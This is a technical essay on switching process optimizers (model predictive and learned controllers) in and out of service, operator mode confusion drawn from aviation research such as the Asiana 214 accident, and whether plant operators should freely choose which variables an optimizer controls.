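MathWorks' *Switch Controller Online and Offline with Bumpless Transfer* compares a controller with and without this feedback. The simulated plant has one output and one input, which can range from −1 to 1. From time 0 to 90 the controller runs in automatic, and the plant output moves smoothly from 0 to its target of −0.5. At time 90 the simulation switches to manual, and the simulated operator sets the input to −0.5 for 10 time units and then to 0. The plant's steady-state gain is 2, so the output falls towards −1 and then settles at 0.

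In the first run, the controller receives the operator's input and the plant's output. It stops optimizing but uses the two signals to keep updating its estimate of the plant's internal state. The trace of the controller's output matches the operator's input. When the simulation returns to automatic at time 180, the controller starts from the operator's last value, and both traces change smoothly as the plant returns to −0.5.

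For the second run, MathWorks removes the feedback and lets the optimization continue during manual operation. The plant output is the same as in the first run until time 180 because the operator makes the same moves, so someone watching only that output could not tell the two runs apart. The controller's output, however, grows until it reaches a limit, because the controller keeps calculating moves to bring the plant to −0.5 and none of them reaches the plant. The estimate of the plant's state also becomes wrong because it includes the effects of those moves. At time 180, the controller's output reaches the plant again and causes a large bump.

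Even a bumpless return may move the plant away from where the operator left it. In the first run, the output had settled at 0, and the controller took it back to −0.5 because nobody had changed the target. A PID loop can avoid this with setpoint tracking, an option in Rosemount's manual that keeps the setpoint equal to the measurement while the loop is in manual mode, so there is no difference to correct when the loop returns to automatic. An optimizer that maximizes profit will still move the plant away from where the operator left it if its limits allow a more profitable point.

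Limits can also force a move when the optimizer is switched back in. Siemens' controller has separate manipulated-variable limits for manual and automatic, and engineers may make the automatic limits narrower if control is stable only near the usual operating point. An operator can therefore leave a variable at a value allowed in manual but outside the automatic range. The optimizer then has to bring the variable back into range, and this move may look unprovoked.

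### States between on and off

In Siemens' procedure for switching in the MPC, the loops start in automatic with their own setpoints. The operator first switches the MPC to automatic, but it only tracks the loops. When the operator then switches the loops to external setpoints, the MPC starts controlling them. If someone interrupts the operator between these two steps, the MPC's status is easy to misread, because it shows as automatic although the MPC is not yet controlling the loops.

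A learned optimizer may also have an advisory state, in which it only proposes setpoints and the operator decides whether to enter them, as at Yokkaichi. The main intermediate states differ as follows.

| State | What the optimizer does | What reaches the loops |
|---|---|---|
| Off, with tracking | Updates its estimate of the plant but does not optimize | Operator's values |
| Automatic, but tracking | Copies the loops' setpoints | Operator's values |
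| Calculating without writing | Works out moves | Operator's values |
| Advisory | Works out moves and shows them | Moves the operator accepts |
| In control | Works out moves and writes them | Optimizer's values |

Some MPC packages use the label "warm", usually for a controller that is running but not writing outputs. The label doesn't show whether the controller is optimizing, tracking or both. The operating procedure should include the definition from the manual for the installed version, so that operators know whether the numbers on the screen are useful advice or copies of what they have already entered.

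Advisory operation gives operators time to compare the optimizer's moves with their own, but they may enter only some of the moves that are meant to be made together. If the optimizer proposes more feed and more steam, and the operator enters only the feed, the result is the same as disabling the optimizer's control of steam. Advice also has no effect on a disturbance until someone acts on it. An operator used to seeing the proposed setpoints change might assume that the plant is changing with them.

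### What a learned optimizer adds

Many learned optimizers need recent history as well as current readings. Imubit's model uses up to two hours of data, and some policies have an internal memory that the network updates at every step. If the program stops while the optimizer is switched out, that memory may still reflect the column's state before the operator took over. If the program keeps running but records its own proposed moves as though the plant had carried them out, it repeats the error in MathWorks' second run.

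The remedy, much as for MPC, is to send the optimizer the actual setpoints at all times, including those the operator entered. After a restart, the optimizer should run without writing setpoints until its history is complete, which takes two hours for a two-hour window. MathWorks similarly advises letting an MPC that starts in manual run until its estimate is accurate before switching it to automatic.

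A correct history doesn't help if the optimizer has learned little about the present conditions. Operators tend to take over when something is unusual, so at switch-in the plant is more likely than at other times to be in a state that was rare in training. Checking each reading against its normal range may not reveal this, because the feed and the steam could both be in range while their combination, high feed with low steam, hardly ever occurred in the plant's history. A linear MPC also loses accuracy far from its usual operating point, but engineers can compare its forecast with what the plant does. A policy that outputs only moves has no forecast to compare, so they would need a separate check of how closely the present state resembles the training data.

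The optimizer may also make a burst of moves when it is switched back in. If the operator has run the column cautiously for several hours, the column is probably far from its most profitable operating point, and the first moves may all push in the same direction. In MPC, move suppression spreads these moves over time. A learned policy needs an equivalent, either from its training or from limits in the DCS.

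Rosemount's loops have ramp rates that limit how fast a setpoint changes, but with a rate of zero, the new setpoint takes effect immediately. The manual describes adjusting the rate in automatic mode, so engineers should test whether it also slows setpoints that come from the optimizer. Separate ramps can also put paired moves out of step, so that extra feed reaches the column before the steam meant to clean that feed.

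### Before switching back in, and at shift handover

Before switching the optimizer back in, the operator needs to know why it came out and whether the cause has gone. If it dropped out because of a faulty analyser, switching it back in before the analyser is repaired is pointless at best. The operator also needs to know the actual mode of each loop, the optimizer's targets, and the position of each manipulated variable relative to its automatic limits.

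Siemens recommends checking the forecasts before first switching an MPC to automatic, and it makes sense to repeat the check whenever the MPC is switched back in. The screen shows the predicted value of each CV at five future points, assuming that the MVs stay where they are. The forecast should start at the current measurement and end where the measurement eventually settles. If the optimizer can calculate moves without sending them to the plant, the operator should also look at its first proposed moves for all the variables together. That makes it easier to discuss a large or puzzling move with an engineer before it reaches the valve.

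The order in which the operator enables the variables can matter. In the feed-and-steam example, if the operator enables the steam first, the optimizer cuts it by 2, then raises it by 5 when the feed is enabled later. Enabling the feed first avoids that reversal. Enabling both together avoids the intermediate modes, but the operator then has more moves to watch.

For a cautious first start, Siemens suggests temporarily narrowing the MV limits around the current values. Someone has to remember to remove this clamp later. Operators should also know how soon to expect the first move. Siemens' example controller runs once every 1,640 seconds, so more than 27 minutes could pass before it makes a move. An operator who expects a response within two minutes might think the switch-in has failed and start changing modes again.

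After a shift change, the operator who has to deal with the result of a change may not be the one who made it. The outgoing operator should pass on which variables are disabled or clamped, why, since when, and what has to happen before someone restores them. The handover should also cover automatic mode changes and recent manual adjustments whose effects have not yet appeared. A log entry such as "Optimizer on, reflux off" leaves most of this out. A better entry would be: "Optimizer back in at 14:10. Reflux disabled since 11:30 because the flow meter reads low; technician due tomorrow. Steam upper limit temporarily 21 instead of 24; restore it when the impurity has been steady for two hours. Feed raised by hand at 17:40, so expect the impurity to keep rising for about an hour."

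## How operators come to misread what automation is doing

Even a good handover note can't list everything an optimizer might do next. The operator has to fill the gaps from a mental model built from training, the screens and watching the optimizer on ordinary days. Most research on how these mental models go wrong is about airline pilots, who began working in the 1980s with automation that had many modes.

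Earl Wiener, who studied Boeing 757 crews for NASA, observed that pilots most often asked three questions about their automation: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, add a fourth: how did the crew get into that mode?

Each question requires different knowledge. Suppose the optimizer in the feed-and-steam example raises the steam by 3 units. The operator can see what it is doing from the steam setpoint. To know why, the operator must know that feed has risen by 5 units and would push the impurity over its limit without the extra steam. To know what comes next, the operator must also know that the steam can rise by only 2 more units.

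### What airline pilots misunderstood

Sarter and Woods studied how pilots used the flight management system, a computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the Boeing 737-300, and 135 (15%) replied. Of these, 45% agreed that there were still modes and features they did not understand. Experienced pilots were less likely to agree, and 67% of those with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft disagreed. These percentages are rough because so few pilots replied, and pilots whom the system had surprised may have been more likely to reply.

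In one incident that the pilots described, air traffic control told a crew to level off 2,000 feet below the planned cruising altitude, and the crew did not update the altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started descending, it stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots worked out why. Another 28 reports were about mode changes that no pilot had commanded. A further 54 were about data entry problems, which often arose because the airline used three slightly different versions of the software and a format that worked in one cockpit failed in another. Plant operators could have similar trouble when a supplier replaces a learned policy without changing the screens.

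Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews during 15 training sessions. The pilots quickly learned recipes for standard tasks but had trouble when a situation departed from them. Some of their knowledge was what psychologists call inert. A pilot might correctly describe how the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, behaves during a normal take-off, but fail to use that knowledge when the crew had to abort the take-off.

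For the third study, 20 pilots flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours' experience with highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Few had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. But when the researchers asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 described pulling the throttles back without mentioning the autothrottle. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle would have pushed them forward again. The other four gave the right answer at once, though one didn't know why it was right.

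During the approach, the researchers switched off the simulated glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indication disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, but some took several minutes to notice. A plant screen has the same weakness if it shows that the optimizer has stopped writing setpoints only by removing a label.

Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots also entered a new target at least once without switching on a mode that would act on it, then waited for the aircraft to respond. An operator could make the same mistake with the Siemens controller described earlier, which can show as automatic while it is only tracking the loops.

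After the flight, one pilot remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots can stay unaware of gaps in their knowledge for years because they get by with a few familiar methods. Situations that would expose the gaps are rare, and when one occurs, the displays may not show what the automation did clearly enough for the pilot to learn from it. If so, plant operators who are asked whether they understand their optimizer will probably overestimate how well they do.

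### How rare conditions drop out of a mental model

Denis Javaux, in work published around 2000, offered an explanation of how experienced users end up with a simplified model of the automation. He treated the automation as a set of conditional rules that people learn mostly by using the system. If a condition is nearly always met, users don't see in everyday use that it matters, and they forget it. Javaux called this frequential simplification.

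In the feed-and-steam column, for example, the optimizer normally holds the feed at +5 and the steam at +3 when both variables are enabled. When the feed gets dirtier, the best response depends on how much steam is left.

| Extra impurity from dirtier feed | Steam | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | +5 |
| 1 | +4 | +5 |
| 2 | +5 | +5 |
| 3 | +5 | +4 |
| 4 | +5 | +3 |

When the feed gets dirtier, the optimizer adds steam until the steam reaches its limit, and only then cuts the feed. If the extra impurity rarely exceeds 2, an operator may see hundreds of cases in which more steam solves the problem and none in which the optimizer cuts the feed. The operator will then learn the rule "dirtier feed, more steam". The rule is right almost every day, so the operator has no reason to doubt it until the optimizer unexpectedly cuts the feed.

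Partial control can make the optimizer cut the feed sooner. If someone clamps the steam at +4, the optimizer starts cutting the feed once the extra impurity exceeds 1. An operator who doesn't know about the clamp has even less reason to expect the cut.

Javaux also described inferential simplification, in which people merge similar rules into one. An operator might reason that when one variable is disabled, the optimizer moves the other a little less. In the example, disabling the steam does reduce the feed move, from +5 to +2, but disabling the feed reverses the steam move, from +3 to −2.

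Sarter and Woods found that pilots did well in routine situations and badly in unusual ones, which fits this account. But the same pattern would appear if the pilots had never learned the rare conditions. To tell forgetting from never learning, researchers would have to test the same people soon after training and again after months of use.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its accident report in 2014.

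The weather was clear, but the runway's glideslope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent largely by eye. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. In this mode, the autopilot flies towards the altitude set on the control panel, which the crew had set to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below 3,000 feet, so the autopilot began to climb.

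The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. The pilot was controlling the aircraft's pitch by hand and believed that the autothrottle was controlling the speed. The cockpit display showed the new mode, but the crew did not notice it.

At 500 feet, the speed was close to its target of 137 knots, but it was falling and the engines were still at idle. A quick look at the speed alone would have been reassuring. At about 200 feet, the crew realized that the aircraft was too low and too slow. They did not try to abandon the landing until the aircraft was below 100 feet, too late for it to climb away.

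In most modes, the autothrottle on this aircraft would have controlled the speed or intervened when it fell too low, but not in HOLD after flight level change. The rule that the autothrottle protects the speed would therefore have held nearly all the time. It is the kind of simplified rule that Javaux describes. The NTSB found that the pilot flying misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together. It listed the complexity of these systems, and inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, among the contributing factors.

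But mode confusion was only part of the cause. The NTSB also blamed the crew's management of the descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing, and it counted fatigue as a contributing factor. The airspeed was displayed throughout, so anyone who kept watching it could have corrected the mistake without understanding the autothrottle.

Something similar could happen on the column if an operator takes over the feed and relies on the optimizer to correct the impurity with steam. If the steam loop has dropped out of remote cascade, nothing is correcting the impurity. A reading at the target wouldn't prove that the impurity is under control, since it might be rising past the target.

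### Design features that confuse operators

Some designs make operators more likely to lose track of what the automation is doing. In 1997, the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson and her colleagues drew on work by Sarter and Woods to list six design features that make mode confusion more likely: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, limits on the operator's authority, unintended side effects and missing feedback.

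An interface is ambiguous if the same display or entry can mean different things. Sarter and Woods describe an aircraft in which pilots set either a rate or an angle of descent in the same window, where 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. On the column, the word "enabled" beside the feed is ambiguous because it appears whether the feed is free to move or clamped.

Behaviour is inconsistent if the same action has different results at different times. Before an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990, the pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, this put it into a descent mode with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods think the pilot did not expect that. An optimizer can be similarly inconsistent. Suppose the steam is at +3 and its upper limit is +5. An operator can lower the limit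 to +4 and then to +3 with no effect, but lowering it to +2 forces the optimizer to cut the feed from +5 to +4.

An indirect mode change happens without a command from the operator. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) recounts a captain's report that turbulence from another aircraft had knocked the autopilot of a Boeing 737 out of its heading mode. Neither pilot noticed until air traffic control intervened, when the aircraft was about 70 degrees off course. On the column, the steam loop might shed to automatic and hold its last setpoint. At first nothing looks different, because the steam stays at +3 and the feed at +5. But when the feed gets dirtier by 1 unit, the optimizer cuts the feed because it can no longer add steam.

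An authority limit prevents an operator's command from taking effect. The limit may have a good reason, such as safety, but an operator who doesn't know about it will expect the command to work. For example, an operator may re-enable the feed while a fault still keeps the feed loop out of remote cascade. The optimizer can't adjust the feed and continues to treat it as a disturbance.

A side effect is a change the operator did not intend. Suppose a downstream tank is nearly full, so the operator takes over the feed and brings it back from +5 to 0. The optimizer responds by cutting the steam from +3 to −2. This is the right move for the column, but an operator who is thinking about the tank may not see why the steam has changed. The cut could also upset another unit on the same steam supply.

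Missing feedback makes all of these harder to spot, but operators can also miss information that is on the screen. Rosenkrans cites Boeing research in which 30–40% of mode changes went undetected even though a green box briefly highlighted them. He also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered mode changes the pilots had not commanded. The cockpit displays showed each change as usual, yet 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

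Engineers can look for some of these features before anyone uses the system. Leveson and Palmer (1997) propose modelling how the software responds to its inputs and searching the model for features that contribute to operators' mistakes. Rosenkrans describes a NASA and Rockwell Collins team that analysed part of a simplified guidance system for a regional jet. The team found hidden modes, ignored commands, unintended side effects and missing feedback.

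### Comparing the operator's model with the machine's

In 2002, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a formal test for whether a user can keep track of a machine. The test requires a model of the machine's states and the events that move it between them, and a model of what the user knows from training, manuals and the display. It also requires a statement of the task, because the task determines which differences between states the user has to recognize.

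The analyst then runs the two models side by side on the same events. If the machine can be in one kind of state while the user's model puts it in another, the user can't do the task reliably. The test also finds mode changes that are missing from the user's model, and changes that the user expects but the machine will not make.

Suppose the column's operator has to predict whether the steam will end up above or below its starting value. The screen shows the feed as either enabled or disabled, so the operator's model has two states.

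| Actual state of the feed | What the screen shows | Operator's prediction for steam | What the optimizer does with steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, upper limit +5 | Enabled | Up | +3 |
| Clamped, upper limit +3 | Enabled | Up | +1 |
| Clamped, upper limit +1 | Enabled | Up | −1 |
| Disabled at 0 | Disabled | Down | −2 |

The design fails in the third row. An engineer who lowers the feed limit from +3 to +1 reverses the steam move, but the screen still shows "enabled" and the operator's prediction stays the same. A "clamped" label wouldn't fix this, because it would appear in both the second and third rows, where the steam moves in opposite directions. The operator also needs to know that the critical value of the limit is +2.

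An operator who only has to predict the direction of the steam can treat the last two rows as the same. But an operator who also has to restore normal operation must tell them apart, because a clamped variable needs a new limit and a disabled one has to be switched back on.

A pass is only as reliable as the model of the user, and a real operator may have forgotten part of the manual or learned a shortcut from a colleague. A learned policy is also harder to check because its response can vary continuously with the state of the plant and may not fall into a short list of modes. Engineers would first have to run it in simulation and group the conditions in which it behaves similarly.

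Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) used a related method in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*. Their model keeps one record of the autopilot's state and another of what the pilot should know about it. When the autopilot changes state without the pilot noticing, the two records no longer match, and the analysis flags a conflict. The method found three such conflicts in an autopilot they had designed. They then tested these predictions by having ten general aviation pilots fly a simulated flight designed to include all three.

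The pilots had learned the autopilot's logic, practised each of the three situations in the simulator, and knew that something abnormal would happen. In the first situation, air traffic control told them to level off because another aircraft was above them, but the autopilot started to climb because the speed was close to its maximum. Only one of the nine pilots who faced this conflict resolved it. According to the paper, the other eight said afterwards that they had not noticed the mode change or the extra height, although its results table lists one of them as having detected the conflict.

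In the second situation, a brief overspeed disconnected the autopilot just before the aircraft reached its assigned altitude. All ten pilots noticed, probably because they were already watching the altimeter, and seven recovered in time. In the third, the aircraft levelled off when it should have been descending. Eight of the nine pilots who faced this conflict noticed it, but only one resolved it. Most concluded that the autopilot had failed, although it was following the rules they had learned that day.

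The experiment was small, and every pilot met the situations in the same order, but it distinguishes two problems that are easy to confuse. In the first situation most pilots did not know what the autopilot was doing, whereas in the third they could see what it was doing but not why. An operator who sees the steam fall and reports a faulty optimizer may be in the same position as the pilots in the third situation.

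### How far the cockpit evidence applies to plants

Pilots and plant operators both supervise automation whose behaviour depends on settings that are easy to overlook, and there is little reason to think that plant operators remember rare conditions any better than pilots do. But Sarter and Woods chose difficult situations on one type of aircraft, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often a refinery operator will misread an optimizer.

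The most obvious difference is that the Asiana crew had seconds to recover, while an operator often has many minutes. But mistakes also take longer to show up in a slow process. While a move is still taking effect, the feed or the weather may change, or another operator may adjust something else. This makes it harder to learn from experience which move caused which result.

Airline pilots must qualify on each type of aircraft and return regularly for simulator checks, while plant operators' training depends much more on the company and the site. Each optimizer is also set up for a particular unit, so operators can't pool their experience as easily as thousands of pilots who fly the same model.

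Plant operators probably have more modes to track than pilots do. Rosenkrans cites a Boeing estimate of about 25 autoflight modes on a typical airliner, whereas eight variables that operators can switch on or off independently give 256 possible sets of enabled variables. Designers have also named the cockpit modes and written procedures for them, but a plant mode such as feed clamped at +1 with steam free probably has no name.

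Shared control causes trouble in both aircraft and plants. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design* (Rodriguez, 2000) describes a flight control computer that can take commands from the pilot or from another computer, and may have to behave differently depending on which is in charge. A steam loop that takes its setpoint from either an operator or an optimizer is much like this. Sarter and Woods add that a system is harder to follow when several people can change it without one another's consent. In a plant, these people include the previous shift and the engineer who set a clamp last week.

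Aviation also has better records of mode confusion than process plants do. Pilots can report it to a NASA database even if nothing serious happened, and Rosenkrans drew his examples from those reports. Process plants seem to have no comparable public source on confusion about optimizers, so a lack of reported cases doesn't show that operators rarely get confused.

### Evidence from control rooms

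Direct evidence from process control includes a field study by Greg Jamieson and Stephanie Guerlain, published in 2000, of refinery operators who worked with MPC. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* cites the study in arguing that operators need to understand how an MPC's control loops work, and that this places a real demand on their mental capacity. The same paper suggests that operators usually check such systems' moves and carry them out themselves. That is true of advisory systems, but many MPCs, including those described earlier, write their own setpoints, so their operators may have to explain a move after it has happened.

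Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues then carried out a cognitive task analysis, a structured study of what operators must know and decide in their work, as part of designing a new MPC display (*The MPC elucidator*, 2002).

Much of the other evidence comes from engineers. Darby and colleagues say that operators clamp variables when they don't understand a controller, and Forbes and colleagues expect operators to question even correct moves when variables have dropped out. Both accounts fit the cockpit research. But engineers mainly see cases where an operator complains, clamps a variable or switches the controller off. They are less likely to hear about an operator who misunderstands the controller and does nothing, as most of the pilots did in the first of Pizziol's situations.

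There appears to be no published observation or test of how well plant operators understand learned optimizers. The closest evidence is the vendor's interview about Yokkaichi, according to which operators were nervous about the AI at first and later became comfortable with it. They may have learned to predict its moves, or they may only have stopped worrying about them.

Researchers could find out with Sarter and Woods's method. Experienced operators would run a simulated column with a learned optimizer. Partway through the session, the researchers would clamp the feed and ask the operators what the steam will do when the feed gets dirtier. Operators who understand the optimizer would probably answer differently from those who merely trust it.

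## Free choice of variables or a few tested combinations

Operators have trouble predicting an optimizer when some of its variables are missing. A plant can train operators for those situations or prevent most such situations. In *Switching off*, Boder describes two schools of thought among control engineers. One gives operators as much freedom as possible to change limits and to drop and restore any variable that isn't critical. The other locks some of the limits, so that operators can only switch the optimizer on or off and change the few limits they need to run the unit.

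Howard Boder, who runs a consultancy that installs such controllers, says that most plants let operators freely choose which variables to enable and few restrict the choice. He says either approach may work better, depending on the site and its operators. A stricter form of restriction would also give the optimizer a short list of enabled sets that engineers have tested, and switch it off whenever the variables enabled at the plant don't match a set on the list.

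### Why most plants leave the choice to operators

Operators often know things about the plant that the optimizer doesn't. Boder says a constraint they care about may have been missing from the controller from the start, or may have become important since. In the feed-and-steam example, suppose a feed pump has begun to vibrate at high flow and the optimizer has no vibration reading. An operator who can change limits may hold the increase in feed to 3 and still earn 8 of the possible 12, while one who can only switch the optimizer off earns nothing from it until someone repairs the pump.

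Free choice also fits the way plants already work. In *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues cite the control engineer Jan Maciejowski's observation that process companies trust operators with a great deal of autonomy. Engineers usually put model predictive control (MPC) above the ordinary control loops so that operators can turn it off if it behaves erratically.

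Some evidence suggests that operators use this freedom carefully. *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) examined 48 hours of data from a distillation column in a refinery's catalytic cracking unit. The controller had 58 high and low limits. The researchers compared the limits in use with those in the controller's documentation, because operators often tighten a limit temporarily to steady the process during a disturbance.

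At the point Vargan and colleagues describe in detail, seven limits were restricting the optimizer. Four were at their documented values, and operators had tightened the other three, from 369 to 368, from 195 to 191.5 and from 326 to 316. The operators restored one of the three after 12 hours. Vargan and colleagues recommend looking more closely at the other two, but conclude that careful tightening rarely changes the structure of the best solution much. Two days on one column is too little to tell how operators behave elsewhere, but these changes were much milder than the clamp that reversed the steam move in the earlier example.

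### Training operators to use that freedom

One of the two kinds of training Boder recommends takes place at the panel. An engineer sits beside the operator during a shift and explains how the optimizer works and how to switch it on and off, change its limits and drop non-critical variables. The engineer repeats this with every operator on every shift and keeps a list of who has had the training, because without one it is easy to miss someone who was on a long break, or an outside operator who covers the panel only occasionally. Boder thinks it is quite reasonable for operators to switch off an optimizer that nobody has explained to them.

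Classroom training usually takes a day, away from shift work. It combines presentations with exercises on a process simulator, preferably one that includes the operators' own units. Boder sees it as a supplement to training at the panel. On the simulator, operators can try things they wouldn't risk on the plant, such as disabling the feed to see the steam reverse.

Training can't fix every disagreement between operators and an optimizer. Boder says that when operators dislike a combination of moves, the moves may be right and need explaining, or engineers may have given the optimizer the wrong priorities. He advises engineers designing a controller to ask several shift operators how they run the unit by hand, which constraints they watch and how they relieve them.

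Forbes and colleagues offer some evidence that training helps. At Saudi Aramco, which has over 100 MPCs at 20 facilities, engineers see clearly better use of MPC where operators attend basic training and talk regularly with engineers. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, and facilities that train their operators well may also maintain their controllers better.

### The Big West debutaniser

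Big West Oil, which runs a single refinery in Utah, trained its operators alongside a learned optimizer. The project is described in a 2025 article in PTQ, a refining trade magazine. The article is not an independent assessment, since one of its two authors works for Big West and the other for Imubit, the optimizer's vendor.

The refinery began with its debutaniser, a column that separates the cracker's gasoline from lighter material. The column was too small for its load and often flooded, meaning liquid built up inside it and spoiled the separation. So operators ran it cautiously, and results varied with who was on shift. The optimizer has two manipulated variables (MVs): the reboiler duty (heat supplied at the bottom) and the temperature at the reflux return. Imubit trained it by reinforcement learning in hundreds of thousands of simulated runs, within constraints that users define.

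Operators could turn the optimizer off, so PTQ recommends building the deepest trust with them. Senior operators checked the model's predictions. During commissioning, operators learned to set constraints and targets and interpret the optimizer's moves. The article reports that the column ran significantly better within a day or two and that its throughput rose by 2%.

Big West later used an offline copy of the optimizer for wider training. Until then, new operators had learned mainly by shadowing a colleague, which limited them to what that colleague knew. In the new sessions, they faced simulated upsets, such as a change in feed rate, a loss of cooling or a limit on reflux, and tried to return the unit to stable, profitable operation while keeping the products on specification. They competed for the best economic result. PTQ also reports that operators learned from watching the optimizer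 that small, continuous adjustments to several variables at once worked better than their usual practice of changing one thing, waiting and taking another sample.

This is a good example of how to train operators, but the article doesn't report whether they could predict the optimizer's moves better afterwards, or how often they dropped one of its variables. The debutaniser is also an easy case for letting operators choose variables freely, because two variables allow only four enabled sets and the article says the team understood the optimizer's moves intuitively. Big West's success may be due as much to the controller's small size as to the training.

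### How free choice can disable an optimizer

Boder describes a less successful case at another refinery, which called him in to look at a large optimization scheme on its catalytic cracker. Separate controllers ran the reactor, the regenerator, the debutaniser and several other distillation columns, and one optimizer coordinated them all. The optimizer had been switched off for quite a while.

Boder found that nearly all the controllers were up against a limit, so the optimizer had no freedom to improve anything. Over time, operators had clamped the high and low limits on most of the flows, temperatures and pressures that the controllers could move. They had also tightened many limits on the controlled variables (CVs), which can include product analyses, valve positions and the pressure differences that warn of flooding.

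He calls this the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers, in petrochemical plants as well as refineries. Operators who clamp the variables are in effect choosing the setpoints themselves again. Each clamp may have been sensible when it was set, but someone has to remember to remove it.

Locked limits prevent operators from gradually disabling an optimizer this way. Operators can still switch it off, but Boder sees that as an advantage because engineers then have to deal with the underlying problem properly. A heavily clamped optimizer can stay on for months without anyone asking why it does so little.

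Limiting operators to a few combinations of variables also makes the optimizer easier to predict and test. If there are only three combinations, operators can practise all of them on a simulator, and engineers can try each one before handing over the controller. Strand's 2012 presentation *MPC in Statoil* describes how engineers at the Norwegian oil company activated an MPC step by step and deliberately challenged it with different combinations of constraints. If a combination caused trouble, they could adjust the models before normal operation began.

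Some learned optimizers already work within limits that engineers choose. Imubit says the optimizer on the catalytic cracker at MOL Group, a Central European oil company, works this way, with the operator acting as a supervisor. Imubit's description doesn't make clear whether operators can tighten those limits further or drop variables.

### What restricted choice costs

The main objection to allowing only a few tested combinations is that a small fault can take the whole optimizer out of service. How much this matters depends on which variable fails and how long people take to restore it.

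Suppose the profits in the feed-and-steam example are hourly and a faulty meter makes the feed unavailable for 10 hours. An operator with free choice disables the feed and leaves the steam enabled, which earns 2 an hour, or 20 in total. Under a rule that requires both variables, the optimizer switches off and earns nothing. But if the operator with free choice forgets to re-enable the feed after the repair, the plant loses 10 an hour, which cancels the gain of 20 in two hours. If the steam is unavailable instead, the feed alone earns 6 an hour, or 60 over the 10 hours. Forgetting to re-enable the steam costs 6 an hour, so it would take 10 hours to cancel that gain.

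This comparison assumes that under the restricted rule someone promptly switches the optimizer back on, which may not happen. Forbes and colleagues warn that operators who don't understand a move may turn an MPC off and leave it off for the rest of the shift.

Boder also thinks locked limits may discourage good operators from being creative and managing constraints actively. Skill is also a concern. Operators who must switch off the whole optimizer have to run everything by hand, but a practitioner in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* says they quickly lose their feel for how far to move each variable.

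Operators who can choose variables freely may still switch off the whole controller. Boder observes that when something goes wrong with a large controller, operators tend to switch all of it off and don't always take the trouble to isolate the faulty part. The refinery with the clamped cracker had free choice and still ended up with its optimizer off. Being able to drop one variable helps only if operators have the knowledge and time to identify which one to drop.

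Locked limits don't guarantee that the optimizer will stay within tested combinations, either. Operators may still be able to take a loop out of cascade on the DCS, which removes that variable even if the optimizer's screen doesn't allow it. Variables also reach their limits without operator action. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* gives the example of a plant that switches from maximizing production to minimizing costs. Different MVs then reach their limits, and the controller may perform poorly because engineers probably never commissioned it with that combination.

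Elnawawi and colleagues describe two incidents of this kind on the catalytic cracker at Burnaby. In the first, the controller suddenly cut the feed, and around that time about 30 of the 108 variables reached or left a limit. Plant engineers thought a lighter crude oil and a build-up of ethane in one column were the most likely cause, rather than a change by an operator.

In the second incident, the controller had to keep the pressure difference across a catalyst valve above a safe minimum, because otherwise hydrocarbons could flow backwards into the regenerator and explode. To do this, it could adjust the pressure difference between the reactor and the regenerator, the reactor's outlet temperature or the feed rate. When the reactor–regenerator pressure difference reached its limit, the controller lowered the outlet temperature, which was the next best option under the costs engineers had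 assigned. Locking the operators' switches would not have prevented that change. But the incident shows why operators should not be able to drop certain CVs, even at plants where they can otherwise choose variables freely.

Supporters of free choice can suggest reminding operators about forgotten clamps. Vargan and colleagues wrote a program that calculates the shadow price of each active limit and lists the limits operators should restore, most valuable first. They checked the ranking by solving the whole problem again with each documented limit restored, and got the same order throughout the 48 hours. The program takes about seven seconds for each operating point, and the refinery uses it. Such a list leaves the decision to operators, but it works only if someone reads it and the documented limits are still correct.

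### Splitting a large controller

A plant can also avoid part of the problem by using smaller controllers. If a faulty variable belongs to one of several MPCs, operators can turn off that MPC and leave the rest running. Forbes and colleagues say that companies often split very large controllers because they are hard to operate and maintain. Some MPC packages offer sub-controllers, which divide one large controller into parts. Boder expects operators to be less likely to switch off a controller unnecessarily if it is small.

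Splitting a controller also reduces the number of combinations to test. A controller with eight variables has 256 possible combinations of enabled variables. Two controllers with four variables each have 16 apiece, so engineers can test them separately with 32 tests. If the two controllers affect each other more than slightly, engineers also have to test how each one behaves while the other changes.

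The feed-and-steam example shows how engineers can lose profit by splitting variables that should be adjusted together. A single controller adjusting both the feed and the steam would earn a profit of 12. Suppose instead that one controller adjusts only the feed and another only the steam, and both keep impurity within its limit. If the feed controller acts first, it raises the feed by 2 and uses up all the permitted impurity. The steam controller then adds no steam, because steam costs money and the product already meets its specification, so the profit stays at 6. If the steam controller acts first, it cuts the steam by 2, which also uses up the permitted impurity. The feed controller then can't raise the feed, and the profit stays at 2.

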